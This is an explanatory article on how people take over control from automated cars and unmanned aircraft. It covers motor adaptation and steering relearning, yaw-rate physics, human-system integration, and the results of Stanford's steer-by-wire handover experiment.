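# Handing control from automated cars and unmanned aircraft to people: motor learning and the limits of human-system integration

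## What is a control handover, and which two claims are in dispute?

A control handover is the transfer of control over a vehicle from an automated system, or from another operator, to a person. Handovers occur in automated cars, which drive themselves under some conditions and need a human driver under others, and in unmanned aircraft, which crews on the ground fly or supervise by radio. The person's part in a handover is the takeover, which begins when they notice the need to act and ends when they have stable control. The takeover is difficult because the person resumes a task that has continued without them. The vehicle's state may have changed since they last controlled it, and it may respond differently to the controls.

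A driver steers through a town at 40 km/h, switches on the automation at the motorway entrance and starts to answer emails. Twenty minutes later the car is travelling at 110 km/h and the lane markings ahead have faded. A chime and a dashboard message, together called a takeover request, signal that the driver must resume control. The driver has to put down the phone, look at the road, work out where the other cars are, and steer. The driver last steered at town speed, and at 110 km/h the same turn of the wheel changes the car's direction faster.

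The second case comes from military aviation. *Human Factors Considerations in Migration of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operator Control* (Tvaryanas, 2006), a review for the US Air Force, describes aircraft that a pilot has to fly by hand during take-off and landing. Hand-flying requires a radio link with little delay, so this pilot works from a control station within line of sight of the airfield. After take-off, the pilot hands the aircraft over to a distant station, whose crew supervises the flight. The receiving pilot takes charge of an aircraft already in motion, has only a camera view and instrument readings to go by, and may have to wait a second or more to see the effect of a command.

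### Types of handover

Handovers differ in who starts them and in how much warning the person gets. For cars, Wintersberger, Green and Riener, in *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, distinguish scheduled, imminent and driver-initiated handovers. A scheduled handover comes at a point that the car's system can predict, such as a motorway exit, so the driver can have ample notice. An imminent handover comes when the automation meets a situation it cannot handle, and the driver has only seconds. In a driver-initiated handover, the driver takes the wheel unprompted, perhaps out of boredom or distrust. McCall, McGee and colleagues (2019), in *A taxonomy of autonomous vehicle handover situations*, similarly separate scheduled, emergency and non-emergency handovers, and distinguish those the system starts from those the driver starts.

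Some handovers fit none of these descriptions, because the automation fails or reaches its limit without signalling it. In these unannounced handovers, the person has to notice that they need to act. Better engineering can make them rarer but probably cannot eliminate them. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human-Systems Integration Issues for UASs and Automation Technologies* (2018), Bill Kaliardos of the US Federal Aviation Administration said that everyone would like automation to give warning before it fails, but that failure often depends on things outside the automation, such as ice on the road, and on a wider context that the automation cannot assess.

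Unmanned aviation has all four types. A crew change at the end of a shift is planned, while a malfunction in flight may force an urgent transfer to someone better placed to handle it. Hobbs, in the chapter *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, reports a person-initiated case in which a pilot ordered the aircraft into a holding pattern, saw it turn the wrong way and overrode it. A less familiar case is lost link, the loss of the radio connection. The aircraft follows a pre-programmed procedure until the connection returns, and control then reverts to the pilot at a time nobody chose.

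The end of a takeover can be defined in different ways, and the choice of definition affects the first of the two disputes. Wintersberger and colleagues divide the process into preparation, perception of the signal, suspension of whatever else the driver was doing, and the handover proper, which can be "sufficient" or "full". A sufficient handover is complete once the driver is physically able to drive, which researchers can identify by a steering movement of two degrees or a brake pedal pressed by five per cent. A full handover also requires that the driver understands the traffic situation and is fit to drive. Wintersberger and colleagues complain that many studies stop measuring at the first physical response. A driver can respond promptly and still steer badly for some time afterwards, and any relearning of steering would happen in this later period.

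### Who must do what in an automated car

The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0, which has no automation, to Level 5, where the car can drive anywhere without a driver. Handovers to a human driver matter most at Levels 2, 3 and 4.

| Level | What the car does | What the person must do | What happens at the automation's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road throughout and be ready to correct the car at any moment | The driver must notice and act, with or without a signal |
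| 3, conditional automation | Drives itself within set conditions | Stay available and respond to a takeover request | The driver must take over in the time allowed |
| 4, high automation | Drives itself within set conditions and can reach a safe state alone | Nothing, as long as those conditions hold | If nobody takes over, the car makes a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping |

A Level 2 driver remains responsible for the driving even when the car does most of the physical work. The driver is there to catch what the automation misses, so unannounced handovers are part of the design.

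*The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* (Berger, Damm and colleagues, 2026) describes a Level 3 driver who may read a newspaper, do office work or watch a video, but must take over within a given interval when the car's system cannot cope. While the car drives itself, the driver probably loses track of the traffic, especially when absorbed in something else. This inattention, which Level 3 permits, makes taking over difficult.

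At Level 4, safety no longer depends on the person's response, but handovers still happen, for instance when the car leaves the roads on which it can drive itself. Clark, Stanton and Revell, in *Conditionally and highly automated vehicle handover*, treat handover at Levels 3 and 4 as a transfer of responsibility as well as control. The two do not always transfer together. *A taxonomy of autonomous vehicle handover situations*, drawing partly on interviews with insurers, identifies gaps between legal liability for an accident and what drivers in different conditions need to know about the situation around them, so a driver may be responsible for a car before taking in its surroundings.

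### The parts of an unmanned aircraft system

The word "unmanned" applies only to the aircraft. The system also includes a crew, a control station on the ground, and a data link between the station and the aircraft. The station may be a laptop or a room full of screens. The link carries commands to the aircraft and returns instrument readings and camera images. The crew usually includes a pilot and, for larger military aircraft, a second operator for the camera and other sensors. Mission planners and maintenance staff support them.

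The delay in the link shapes much of the pilot's job. According to Hobbs, a command sent through a nearby ground antenna can take about a tenth of a second to reach the aircraft, mostly because of signal processing at either end, and the reply takes about as long. By satellite, the round trip can exceed a second. A remote pilot experiences both delays, whereas a hobbyist who watches a model aeroplane directly experiences only the outward one. Even delays of less than a tenth of a second can impair tasks that require continuous correction. An aircraft that needed constant hand movements to stay level would be difficult to fly by satellite and could not survive a break in the link, so nearly all unmanned aircraft carry some automation on board.

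Unmanned aircraft vary in how much of the flying is automated. In the least automated, a pilot flies with stick and rudder, either watching the picture from a forward camera or, with some small military aircraft, standing beside the runway and looking at the aircraft itself. In others, the pilot selects a heading or an altitude from a menu and the autopilot holds it. The most automated follow a programmed route while the crew monitors their progress.

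The last two arrangements are forms of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and intervenes while a computer does the moment-to-moment work. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor whose talk appears in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), contrasted this with manual control, in which the operator acts on the task directly, without a computer in between. She warned against assigning a whole system a single level of automation, since different functions and phases of flight may have different levels.

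Because the crew is not on board, control can also pass from person to person in ways that a conventional cockpit does not allow. Tvaryanas lists three: a new crew relieves the old one at the same station, one station hands the aircraft to another, or crew members pass control of a function between them. The first is unavoidable when an aircraft stays up for longer than a day, because no pilot can stay at the controls that long. The second is often due to distance, as in the example of the hand-flown take-off.

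### Situation awareness and human-system integration

Situation awareness means knowing what is around the vehicle, what it means, and what is about to happen. A driver with good situation awareness has seen the lorry in the next lane, realised that it is gaining, and expects it to block a lane change in a few seconds. Each part can fail separately. For example, a driver may see the lorry in the mirror but misjudge its speed.

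Remote pilots have particular trouble here. Mica Endsley, an engineer who did much to establish the concept, told the National Academies workshop that this is partly because the camera gives a narrow view, often points away from the direction of flight, and produces a poor image. More generally, she said, the more reliable the automation, the less likely its human supervisor is to be aware of critical information and able to take over when needed. If she is right, making automation more reliable does not by itself make the remaining handovers easier.

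Human-system integration is a much wider and less tidy idea. It means designing equipment, staffing, training, procedures and safety together around the people who operate a system. Cooke, Rowe and colleagues (2017) list its components in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (the book, not Hobbs's chapter of the same name). Human factors, or human engineering, concerns the fit between people and their displays, controls and tasks. Manpower is the number of people the work requires, and personnel concerns who they should be and how to select them. The other components are training, safety, occupational health, the working environment, survivability (protecting the crew from harm) and habitability (decent living and working conditions).

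Human-system integration treats its components together because they interact. Cooke and colleagues give the example of a display that overlays target waypoints on the camera picture to improve the operator's situation awareness. The overlay also clutters the screen and adds to the workload, and it may create new demands on training and selection. A designer who tested the display alone could count it a success and leave the crew worse off. Human factors in the narrower sense is therefore only one component of human-system integration.

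### The first claim: drivers must relearn steering after some handovers

The first claim is that a driver needs a period of motor relearning after the handover, even if forewarned, when the relation between the steering wheel and the car's motion has changed since the driver last steered. In motor relearning, the brain uses the errors made while steering to correct its prediction of what a turn of the wheel will do.

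The word "some" limits the claim, whose main support is an experiment in a real car at Stanford University. In *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, Russell, Harbott and colleagues (2016) report that drivers need to adapt to changes in steering ratio (the degrees of steering-wheel turn needed for one degree at the road wheels), but not to changes in steering torque, the force felt at the wheel. Crosbie reported in the online magazine Inverse that drivers "struggle to steer properly" on taking back control, and quoted the paper's condition that the relation between steering angle and vehicle motion has changed before the handover. Stanford Bio-X also noted that the study addressed one specific example of handover, in a test vehicle that did not represent any system then available.

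The claim would be wrong if forewarned drivers steered as accurately through the first bends after a change in the steering as drivers who had met no change. It would also be wrong if both groups steered equally badly, because the cause would then lie in attention, situation awareness or getting eyes and hands back to the task, rather than in a faulty prediction about the wheel. If drivers are relearning the steering, their errors should shrink from one manoeuvre to the next. When the steering returns to normal, they should err for a while in the opposite direction, which researchers call an aftereffect. Poor steering without this pattern would suggest another cause.

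Another objection is that the effect is real but may not matter much in practice. Drivers change speed every day, so they may already have learned how the wheel behaves at every speed. If so, studying how they relearn steering with an unfamiliar ratio might reveal little about a motorway handover in their own car.

### The second claim: human-system integration limits unmanned aviation more than technology does

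The second claim is that shortcomings in human-system integration do more than shortcomings in the aircraft's technology to restrict what unmanned aviation can do safely and routinely. Technology here means engines, airframes, sensors, onboard computers and radio links.

Few sources state the claim this strongly. Tvaryanas comes closest, writing that human cognitive and information-processing capabilities "are the main limiting factor" for the performance of unmanned systems. But Tvaryanas is comparing those capabilities with lack of oxygen, acceleration and other bodily hazards that a pilot on the ground escapes, not with engine failures. Cooke and colleagues argue that the armed forces put experimental aircraft into service before anyone had attended to human-system integration, and that the aircraft got attention at the expense of the control station. That is evidence of neglect, but a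 neglected problem need not be the biggest one. Hobbs blames the high accident rate of unmanned aircraft partly on uncertified components and a lack of backup systems, and partly on designers' inadequate attention to human factors. The dispute is therefore about how much each kind of cause contributes, and the share of accidents involving each kind bears directly on it.

The claim would be weaker if unmanned aircraft with well-designed control stations and properly trained crews still crashed mainly because of mechanical or link failures, or if authorities kept them out of shared airspace mainly because their equipment was inadequate. If better hardware alone reduced accidents to the level of conventional aircraft, that would be even stronger evidence against the claim.

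An accident attributed to pilot error supports the claim about human-system integration only if the error traces back to something that integration covers, such as a confusing control, an overlong shift or a gap in training. Some causes are also hard to classify. The one-second delay of a satellite link is a property of the technology, but whether it endangers the aircraft depends on whether the design requires the pilot to fly by hand despite the delay. Two analysts can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same accident if one files it under "link" and the other under "control station design".

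## How do people learn to steer, and why does a change of speed upset it?

Experienced drivers rarely think about how far to turn the wheel. Russell (2015), in the Stanford dissertation *Driver Adaptation to Changes in Automobile Handling Properties*, attributes this to an internal model, the brain's learned prediction of what a movement will produce. For a driver, it predicts how the car will move when the steering wheel turns. Ice, a power-steering failure or a higher speed can change how the car responds to steering. The driver then needs the motor relearning described earlier, which researchers call motor adaptation.

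### Planned commands, errors and corrections

Suppose a driver enters a bend in a car that responds more sharply than expected. The driver's brain plans to turn the wheel, say, 20 degrees to the left, because its internal model predicts that this will keep the car on the bend. The model also predicts what the driver will see and feel as the car turns. The car turns further than predicted, and the difference between prediction and result, called a sensory prediction error, alters the model slightly. At the next bend the driver turns the wheel a little less, and after several bends the error is small.

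The driver also corrects within each bend by watching where the car is heading. This feedback control lags because signals take time to travel through the nerves and the brain takes time to process them, so each correction responds to where the car was a moment earlier. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car travels three metres in a tenth of a second. Russell notes that the delays are too long for feedback alone to produce accurate movements, so the planned part of the command has to be roughly right from the start. Adaptation changes this planned part. A driver whose internal model is wrong can probably still keep the car on the road, but only through a series of late corrections.

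Adaptation differs from learning a new skill. In Russell's example, a pianist who learns a new song by listening to the notes is learning a skill, which improves performance. A pianist who learns to play the same song as well as before with weights on the wrists is adapting, which can at best restore the earlier standard. The two also take different amounts of time. *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning* (Tsay, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the change in simple laboratory tasks happens within a few minutes, while complex skills take hours, days or weeks. A licensed driver who meets an unfamiliar steering response already has the skill and only needs to adapt it.

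### Prism glasses and altered cursors

In 1866 the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz had people reach for a target while wearing prism glasses, which shifted everything they saw to one side. At first they missed by about the size of the shift. Their errors shrank as they repeated the movement, and when they took the glasses off they missed on the opposite side, which is called an aftereffect. Laboratories still use this procedure, and *Inter-Task Transfer of Prism Adaptation through Motor Imagery* describes people compensating over a couple of trials.

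The aftereffect matters because a person who was only aiming to one side on purpose could stop once the glasses came off. *Limited Plasticity of Prismatic Visuomotor Adaptation* therefore suggests that the fast early improvement may come from a mix of deliberate and automatic mechanisms, and that the aftereffect probably comes from an automatic one.

Later experiments replaced the prisms with a screen. Participants use a handle to move a cursor to a target and cannot see their arm. Experimenters can rotate the cursor's direction, reverse it, or change its gain, which is how far the cursor moves for each centimetre of hand movement. They can instead change the forces on the arm by having a robotic handle push the hand, adding weight to the arm, or running the experiment in a rotating room. Russell describes the usual design as a baseline block, a training block with the change in place, and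 a final block without it. The learning curves typically fall steeply at first and then flatten.

Many of these movements last only 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, so feedback has little time to influence them and they mainly reflect the planned command. Steering through a bend takes longer, and an experiment by Conditt and colleagues, which Russell cites, comes closer to that duration. Its movements lasted about two seconds, and aftereffects persisted throughout.

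A change in cursor gain is the nearest laboratory equivalent to a car that responds more sharply. Krakauer and colleagues found that people learned altered gains and rotated directions at different rates, and transferred the learning to untrained movements to different extents. Results from rotation experiments, which are the most detailed, may therefore not show how quickly or how much drivers adapt their steering. Reaching experiments also keep the torso still, whereas drivers feel the car's motion through their whole body.

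Some evidence suggests that drivers rescale their steering. In a master's thesis, *Real-time Vehicle Steering Sensitivity Adaptation*, Staps (2021) reanalysed simulator recordings of 24 people driving at 80 km/h with steering ratios of 12:1 and 40:1. On a winding road, the size of their steering-wheel movements changed roughly in line with the ratio. But each recording covered nearly eight minutes, so the averages do not show how quickly the drivers adjusted.

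### A trial-by-trial model

A simple equation reproduces both the learning curve and the aftereffect. It belongs to a family called state-space models, which track a learner's correction from one trial to the next:

x(n+1) = A·x(n) + B·e(n), where e(n) = p − x(n)

Here p is the size of the change the learner faces, x(n) is the correction the learner makes on trial n, and e(n) is the error left over. B is the learning rate, the share of each error that the learner adds to the next correction. A is retention, the share of the correction that carries over to the next trial. For a driver, a trial might be one bend or one lane change.

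This example uses the illustrative values A = 0.98, B = 0.3 and p = 1, which nobody has fitted to drivers. On the first trial the learner makes no correction, so the error is 1. The correction on the second trial is 0.98 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which leaves an error of 0.70. On the third trial the correction is 0.98 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.50. After ten trials the experimenter removes the change by setting p to 0.

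| Trial | Change, p | Correction, x | Error, e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.92 | −0.92 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.62 | −0.62 |
| 13 | 0 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| 14 | 0 | 0.29 | −0.29 |

On trial 11 the correction the learner has built up becomes the error, with its sign reversed, and takes several more trials to fade. However long the training lasts, the correction levels off at about 0.94, short of 1, where the learner forgets as much between trials as they learn from the remaining error.

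The equation has no term for a warning. The claim that drivers must relearn steering even when forewarned means, in terms of the equation, that x is still close to zero at the first bend after the handover. A driver could start with a higher x by deciding to steer differently or by remembering having driven this way before, but the basic model includes neither.

*Contextual effects in sensorimotor adaptation adhere to associative learning rules* lists several other findings that the basic model cannot explain. In spontaneous recovery, an earlier adaptation reappears without any error to prompt it. In savings, people adapt faster the second time they encounter the same change. Researchers have extended the model to cover such cases, for example by adding several states that learn and forget at different rates.

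### Conscious strategy and implicit adaptation

People can also compensate on purpose. In one common experiment, the cursor moves at 45 degrees to the hand, and participants learn to compensate for the rotation. When the experimenter then removes it and tells them to reach straight for the target, the average aftereffect is only about 15 to 25 degrees, according to Tsay and colleagues. Much of the rest of the compensation is conscious strategy. When researchers ask participants before each reach where they intend to aim, many point well to one side of the target.

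A strategy can change abruptly and can grow with the size of the disturbance, but it takes thought and makes people's performance more erratic. Implicit adaptation, which happens outside awareness, is gradual, reaches a similar size for a wide range of rotations, and continues whether or not the person wants it to.

A warning that the steering has changed mainly helps a driver form a strategy, such as turning the wheel less at the first bend, though a general warning does not specify how much less. People also use strategies less well while doing a second task, so a driver who has just put down a phone and is looking for nearby traffic may be least able to use one. Tsay and colleagues add that older adults are markedly worse at using strategies, while their implicit adaptation is as good as younger people's or better. Warnings might therefore help older drivers less, although this evidence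 comes from reaching tasks.

Recent experiments complicate the division into conscious and implicit learning. In *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026) delayed the cursor feedback by 1.5 seconds, which almost eliminates the usual recalibration from prediction errors. They increased the rotation by half a degree per reach, up to 70 degrees. When told at intervals to reach straight for the target, participants were still off by 10 to 14 degrees. Wang and colleagues attribute this to implicit aiming, in which people blame part of the error on bias in their own movements and keep correcting for it without realising.

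What the experimenters told participants beforehand affected the size of the aftereffect. When they described the coming rotation in detail, the aftereffect was 6.4 degrees smaller than in the original experiment. When they said instead that people's movements tend to become biased with repetition, it was 9.2 degrees larger. Even the detailed warning reduced the unintended correction without removing it.

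Another result from the same experiment is more favourable to warnings. When a 70-degree rotation was introduced all at once and participants knew about it, they could adopt a strategy and then drop it with almost no aftereffect. A driver who takes the wheel after twenty minutes of automation also meets the new steering response all at once, so this condition resembles the handover more than the gradual one does. But the experiment used a 1.5-second delay that suppressed recalibration, and a car responds to the wheel without that delay, so the driver would also recalibrate.

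### Recalling an internal model learned earlier

Drivers have driven at town and motorway speeds many times, and perhaps need only recall what they learned. Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert (2021), in *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires*, propose that people store separate motor memories for different contexts. In their theory, people adapt both by creating and updating memories and by changing how strongly each existing memory is expressed.

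*Structuring the World*, a review, stresses that people seldom know for certain when a context has changed or whether they have met the new one before, so they have to infer both. A driver might use the speedometer, the noise of the tyres and the look of the road. An account of the research by Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute says that apparently lost memories can return when a person believes the old context is back, and that the researchers confirmed this with new experiments. *The effects of probabilistic context inference on motor adaptation* used a simplified version of the theory to reproduce savings, spontaneous recovery and the effects of sensory cues. This is useful support for the theory, but the study modelled existing experiments chosen to represent those effects and did not test new predictions on drivers.

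If drivers adjust mainly by recalling what they have already learned, a familiar change of speed should cause little trouble. The driver would recognise motorway driving and use the matching internal model. Mistakes would come from misjudging the context, as when a driver looks up from a phone and steers as if still in town, and they could disappear as soon as the driver noticed the speed. With an unfamiliar steering ratio, the driver has no matching memory and must build one by learning from errors.

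Aftereffects can help distinguish relearning from recalling a stored way of moving. According to Tsay and colleagues, recall produces no aftereffect because it leaves the underlying link between intention and movement unchanged. An aftereffect in drivers would therefore point towards relearning. The absence of one would be weaker evidence, since Russell treats an aftereffect as sufficient but not necessary proof of adaptation.

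### How speed changes the car's response

In a car with a fixed steering ratio, as Staps points out, drivers must make large wheel movements at low speed and more precise ones at high speed, a difference that some modern cars reduce by varying the ratio. Engineers measure the car's response by its yaw-rate gain, which is how fast it rotates for a given steering-wheel angle. In a steady turn,

yaw-rate gain = U / (N(L + K·U²))

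U is the speed in metres per second, N is the steering ratio, and L is the wheelbase, the distance in metres between the front and rear axles. K is the understeer gradient, in s²/m, which measures how much more the front wheels must turn as the car corners harder, because the front tyres slip sideways more than the rear ones.

The formula comes from treating the car as a bicycle, with one wheel in place of each pair. To follow a bend of radius R, the front wheel needs an angle of L/R for the geometry plus K·U²/R for the tyre slip, and the steering wheel has to turn N times as far. The car rotates at U/R. Dividing this rate by the steering-wheel angle cancels R and gives the formula. The formula applies to gentle steering at constant speed, when the sideways force from the tyres is proportional to their slip.

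Suppose a driver turns the wheel by 10 degrees in a car with L = 2.7 m and N = 15. If K = 0, the car rotates at 1.0 degree per second at 4 m/s (14 km/h) and at 7.4 degrees per second at 30 m/s, so the gain rises 7.5 times, in proportion to the speed. If K = 0.00432 s²/m, the car rotates at 0.96 and 3.0 degrees per second at the same two speeds, and the gain rises only about 3.15 times. Changing the steering ratio from 15:1 to 2:1, as in the Stanford handover experiment, also raises the gain 7.5 times, so it matches this increase in speed only for a car with no understeer.

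How much the gain rises with speed depends heavily on K. The example's value of 0.00432 is an illustration, not an average for production cars. The mass and tyre stiffness that Staps gave a simulated car imply a much lower K, about 0.0005 for ordinary front-wheel steering. With that car's wheelbase of 2.88 m, the gain would be about 6.5 times as high at 30 m/s as at 4 m/s.

Data from a real car suggest stronger understeer. Staps used published road measurements of a 2015 Renault Talisman to estimate yaw-rate gains of 0.28 in comfort mode and 0.36 in sport mode, at about 85 km/h. With N = 15 and L = 2.7 m, the formula predicts 0.58 for K = 0 and 0.31 for K = 0.00432. The higher K fits much better, but the steering ratio is assumed, and Staps based the estimate on a four-wheel-steering model. Steering the rear wheels in the same direction as the front wheels would also lower the gain. For cars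 that understeer, 7.5 is best read as an upper limit, and some may fall well below it.

The difference is larger still for a driver who gives up the wheel at 40 km/h and takes it back at 110 km/h. With K = 0 the gain rises by a factor of 2.75, but with K = 0.00432 it rises by only about a third, because at that K the gain peaks at 90 km/h and then falls slightly.

The driver still has to adjust to a change of speed. Sideways acceleration equals the rate of rotation multiplied by the speed, so even in the understeering car a given turn of the wheel produces about 3.6 times as much sideways acceleration at 110 km/h as at 40 km/h. The driver therefore needs smaller wheel movements to correct the car's position in the lane, but has to turn the wheel about twice as far to hold a bend of a given radius, because K·U² is larger. Lowering the steering ratio, by contrast, reduces the wheel movement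 needed for both. This makes a change of speed more complicated to learn than a change of ratio, though it is also far more familiar.

### Can a driver adjust without steering?

While the automation drives, the person in the driver's seat can see the car speed up. Prism researchers have long studied whether watching is enough to update the internal model. Richard Held and Sanford Freedman compared people who moved their own arms while looking through a prism with people whose arms an experimenter moved for them. According to Russell, only the people who moved their own arms adapted. Held argued that adaptation depends on linking one's own movements to their effects, and that passive movement breaks this link.

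Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo (2020), in *Rediscovering Richard Held*, describe related experiments in which people wore prisms while walking or while an experimenter pushed them in a wheelchair. Only the walkers adapted. In a follow-up, participants controlled the wheelchair themselves and still did not adapt. Held's team took this to mean that practice has to involve the specific action that needs correcting. If they were right, even a driver who monitors the automation attentively gets the wrong kind of practice.

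Other laboratories had mixed success repeating these results. Bermejo and colleagues list several studies that found no significant difference between active and passive movement, and some in which people adapted without moving at all. One explanation is that people adapt when they notice that their hand looks to be in one place but feels as if it is in another, which they can do whether or not they move it themselves. *Seeing Your Error Alters My Pointing* reports aftereffects in people who had only watched someone else make pointing errors. Active movement seems to help, but these findings suggest it isn't essential.

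Mole, Markkula and colleagues (2019) came closer to the handover problem with a simulated driving experiment, reported in *Drivers Fail To Calibrate To Optic Flow Speed Changes During Automated Driving*. They changed the optic flow, the streaming of the scene past a moving viewer. Twenty people travelled round bends at 30 mph. The car drove itself for 10 to 12 seconds, drifting towards the outside of the lane. The driver then took over and steered back to the centre. On some trials the ground texture moved 50 per cent faster or slower than it should have, so the car seemed to speed up or slow down although its speed was constant.

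Drivers steered closer to the inside of the bend with fast texture than with slow when the false speed was present during manual steering. The difference was probably between 3 and 17 centimetres when the false speed was present only during manual steering, and was estimated to be close to zero when it was present only during automation. Mole and colleagues infer that the drivers had probably not adjusted to the apparent speed while the car drove itself. They conclude that a driver who takes over after a real change of speed is likely to steer unsteadily while recalibrating.

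The data also fit a more reassuring interpretation, in which drivers steer by the optic flow they see at each moment and store no correction for it. A false speed during automation would then not affect later steering, as in the experiment, and a driver who took over at a truly higher speed would start to use the correct flow at once. However, Mole and colleagues note that steering errors from false flow take a few seconds to develop, which suggests that even this adjustment is not instant. The experiment could not measure how long it would take after a real change of speed, because the simulated car never changed its speed or its response to the wheel.

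## What did the Stanford handover experiment find?

Russell and colleagues at Stanford University changed how a real car responded to its steering wheel between periods of manual steering. When the wheel became much more sensitive, drivers made far more corrections than before, even though the experimenters had told them what to expect. Within ten short drives, their steering was close to normal again. When the wheel became heavier to turn but the car responded to it as before, drivers hardly changed how they steered.

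The 2016 paper covers these two changes and presents the results as a finding about handovers. The numbers below come from Russell's thesis of the previous year, which describes both experiments in detail and adds two more, on reversed steering and simulated ice. Its broader purpose was to find out whether the motor adaptation seen in reaching experiments also occurs in driving, with handover as one application.

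### The car and the course

Stanford students built the test car, called X1, with steer-by-wire, meaning nothing mechanical connected the steering wheel to the road wheels. A computer read the angle of the steering wheel, and electric motors turned the road wheels to match. The experimenters could therefore change the steering ratio in software. Another motor resisted the driver's hands to imitate the feel of ordinary steering.

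Traffic cones in a car park marked a straight lane about three metres wide, with a gate beyond it to the left and another to the right. Each trial began with the car at rest. Cruise control took it to about 8 m/s (29 km/h) while the driver steered down the straight. Near the end, a light on the front bumper showed which gate to aim for, and the driver changed lane, steered through the gate and braked to a stop. The steering took about 14 seconds.

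The car then steered itself back to the start while the driver worked the accelerator and brake. This kept the driver from practising the altered steering between lane changes. It also made each trial resemble a handover, since the driver took the wheel after a period of automatic steering. Each trial, including the return, took about three minutes.

Every driver completed 20 trials: four with normal steering, ten with altered steering and six with normal steering again. In the ratio experiment, ten drivers aged 23 to 64 went from a steering ratio of 15:1, a standard value, to 2:1. To turn the road wheels by 6 degrees, they had to turn the steering wheel by 90 degrees at the first ratio and by 12 degrees at the second. The experimenters told them before trial 5 that the steering would become very sensitive, and before trial 15 that it would go back to normal, because such an extreme change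 could send a driver off the course.

### Four measures of steering

Reaching experiments usually measure how far the hand misses its target. But a lane change has no single correct path, so Russell measured how the drivers steered and how smoothly the car moved.

Steering reversals are the number of times per second that the driver turns the wheel one way and then back by at least half a degree. A driver whose first movement has the wrong effect must turn the wheel back, so a rise in reversals suggests more corrections.

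Steering speed is the average speed, over the whole trial, at which the driver's movements would turn the road wheels. It too rises when a driver has to correct quickly.

The timing of the steering peak is the time from when the light comes on to the next maximum in the steering angle. Russell links this measure to the planned part of the steering command, and the first two measures mainly to corrections.

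Yaw jerk is the second derivative of the car's rate of rotation, so a low value means a smooth ride.

At 2:1, any movement of the steering wheel turned the road wheels 7.5 times as far, so ordinary unsteadiness of the hands could raise steering speed and yaw jerk even if drivers moved their hands no differently. The reversal count avoids this problem because it uses the same half-degree threshold at the steering wheel for both ratios. Drivers needed much smaller steering-wheel movements at 2:1, so fewer of their corrections should have reached the threshold. A rise in reversals is therefore better evidence that drivers were correcting errors.

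### What happened when the ratio changed

All four measures changed sharply on trial 5, the first trial at 2:1. Russell shows recordings from one representative driver, who had made the earlier lane changes with a large, smooth turn of the wheel and a smaller one back. On trial 5 this driver repeatedly swung the wheel from side to side, both on the straight and during the lane change. Across the group, yaw jerk rose by about 400 per cent and the steering peak came earlier. In Popular Science's *New study*, Lene Harbott, a co-author of the paper, describes drivers who overshot the first big movement and had to correct it to complete the lane change.

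Over the next nine trials the disturbance faded, quickly at first and then more slowly, much as in reaching experiments. Russell compared five of the trials with one another for each measure. The table gives the p-values for the comparisons with trial 4, the last before the change. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the trials did not really differ. Russell counted values below 0.05 as significant.

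| Measure | Trial 5, first altered | Trial 14, last altered | Trial 15, first restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering reversals | below 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Steering speed | below 0.001 | 0.17 | 1.0 |
| Timing of the steering peak | 0.002 | 1.0 | below 0.001 |
| Yaw jerk | below 0.001 | 0.15 | 1.0 |

By trial 14, reversals and timing had returned to their earlier levels. Steering speed and yaw jerk had nearly returned, and Russell calls their adaptation partial. The remaining differences were not significant, but a test on ten drivers can easily miss a real difference, especially after a correction for multiple comparisons. Comparing five trials in pairs gives ten comparisons, so if Russell multiplied each p-value by ten, the uncorrected values for steering speed and yaw jerk were about 0.017 and 0.015, which would be significant without the correction. Russell and colleagues write in the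 paper's abstract that drivers "return to their previous steering behavior", but for these two measures the thesis supports only "nearly return". The remaining differences may reflect incomplete learning or the greater effect of unsteady hands at 2:1.

When the normal steering ratio came back on trial 15, three measures immediately returned to their earlier levels. The steering peak, however, came later than it had before the change and didn't return to normal until trial 20. This delay is an aftereffect, because the peak had at first come earlier at the 2:1 ratio. The car's steering was the same on trials 4 and 15, so the difference must come from the driver. Russell ties the timing of the peak to the planned command, which is where adaptation theory predicts an aftereffect.

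Press accounts describe the aftereffect differently from the thesis. According to R&D World, which carries the text of Stanford's press release, drivers in the restored trials did not turn the steering wheel far enough to complete the lane change. The thesis's four measures do not include the size of the turn, but the two descriptions are compatible. A driver used to 2:1 who turns the wheel too little at first has to keep turning it and so reaches the peak later.

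Drivers' comfort could also explain the late peak. Russell notes that drivers who feel more comfortable with a car may start the lane change later. After ten trials with nervous steering, the ordinary car may have felt easy, and that feeling could have faded over the next six trials. Undershooting would count against this explanation, because comfort alone gives drivers no reason to turn the wheel too little.

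### Heavier steering

In the torque experiment, twelve other drivers, aged 23 to 31, went through the same sequence of trials with a simulated power steering failure. The lane change took roughly twice as much force at the wheel, but the steering ratio stayed the same. Yaw jerk rose by about 10 per cent on the first trial with heavier steering and later returned to its earlier level. The other three measures did not change significantly.

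Russell suggests that the drivers stiffened their arms by tensing opposing muscles together, which would overcome the extra resistance without changing the planned movement. Nobody measured muscle activity, so this remains a hypothesis. Russell also says drivers may have learned to do this within the first heavy trial, too quickly for the measures to detect.

Drivers in both the torque and ratio experiments took the wheel after the car had steered itself back to the start. All of them had advance warning of the changes, according to ISRAEL21c's *Steering an autonomous car may put you on road to disaster*. Only the group with the new ratio steered very differently, so neither taking back the wheel nor nervousness after a warning can explain that group's extra corrections.

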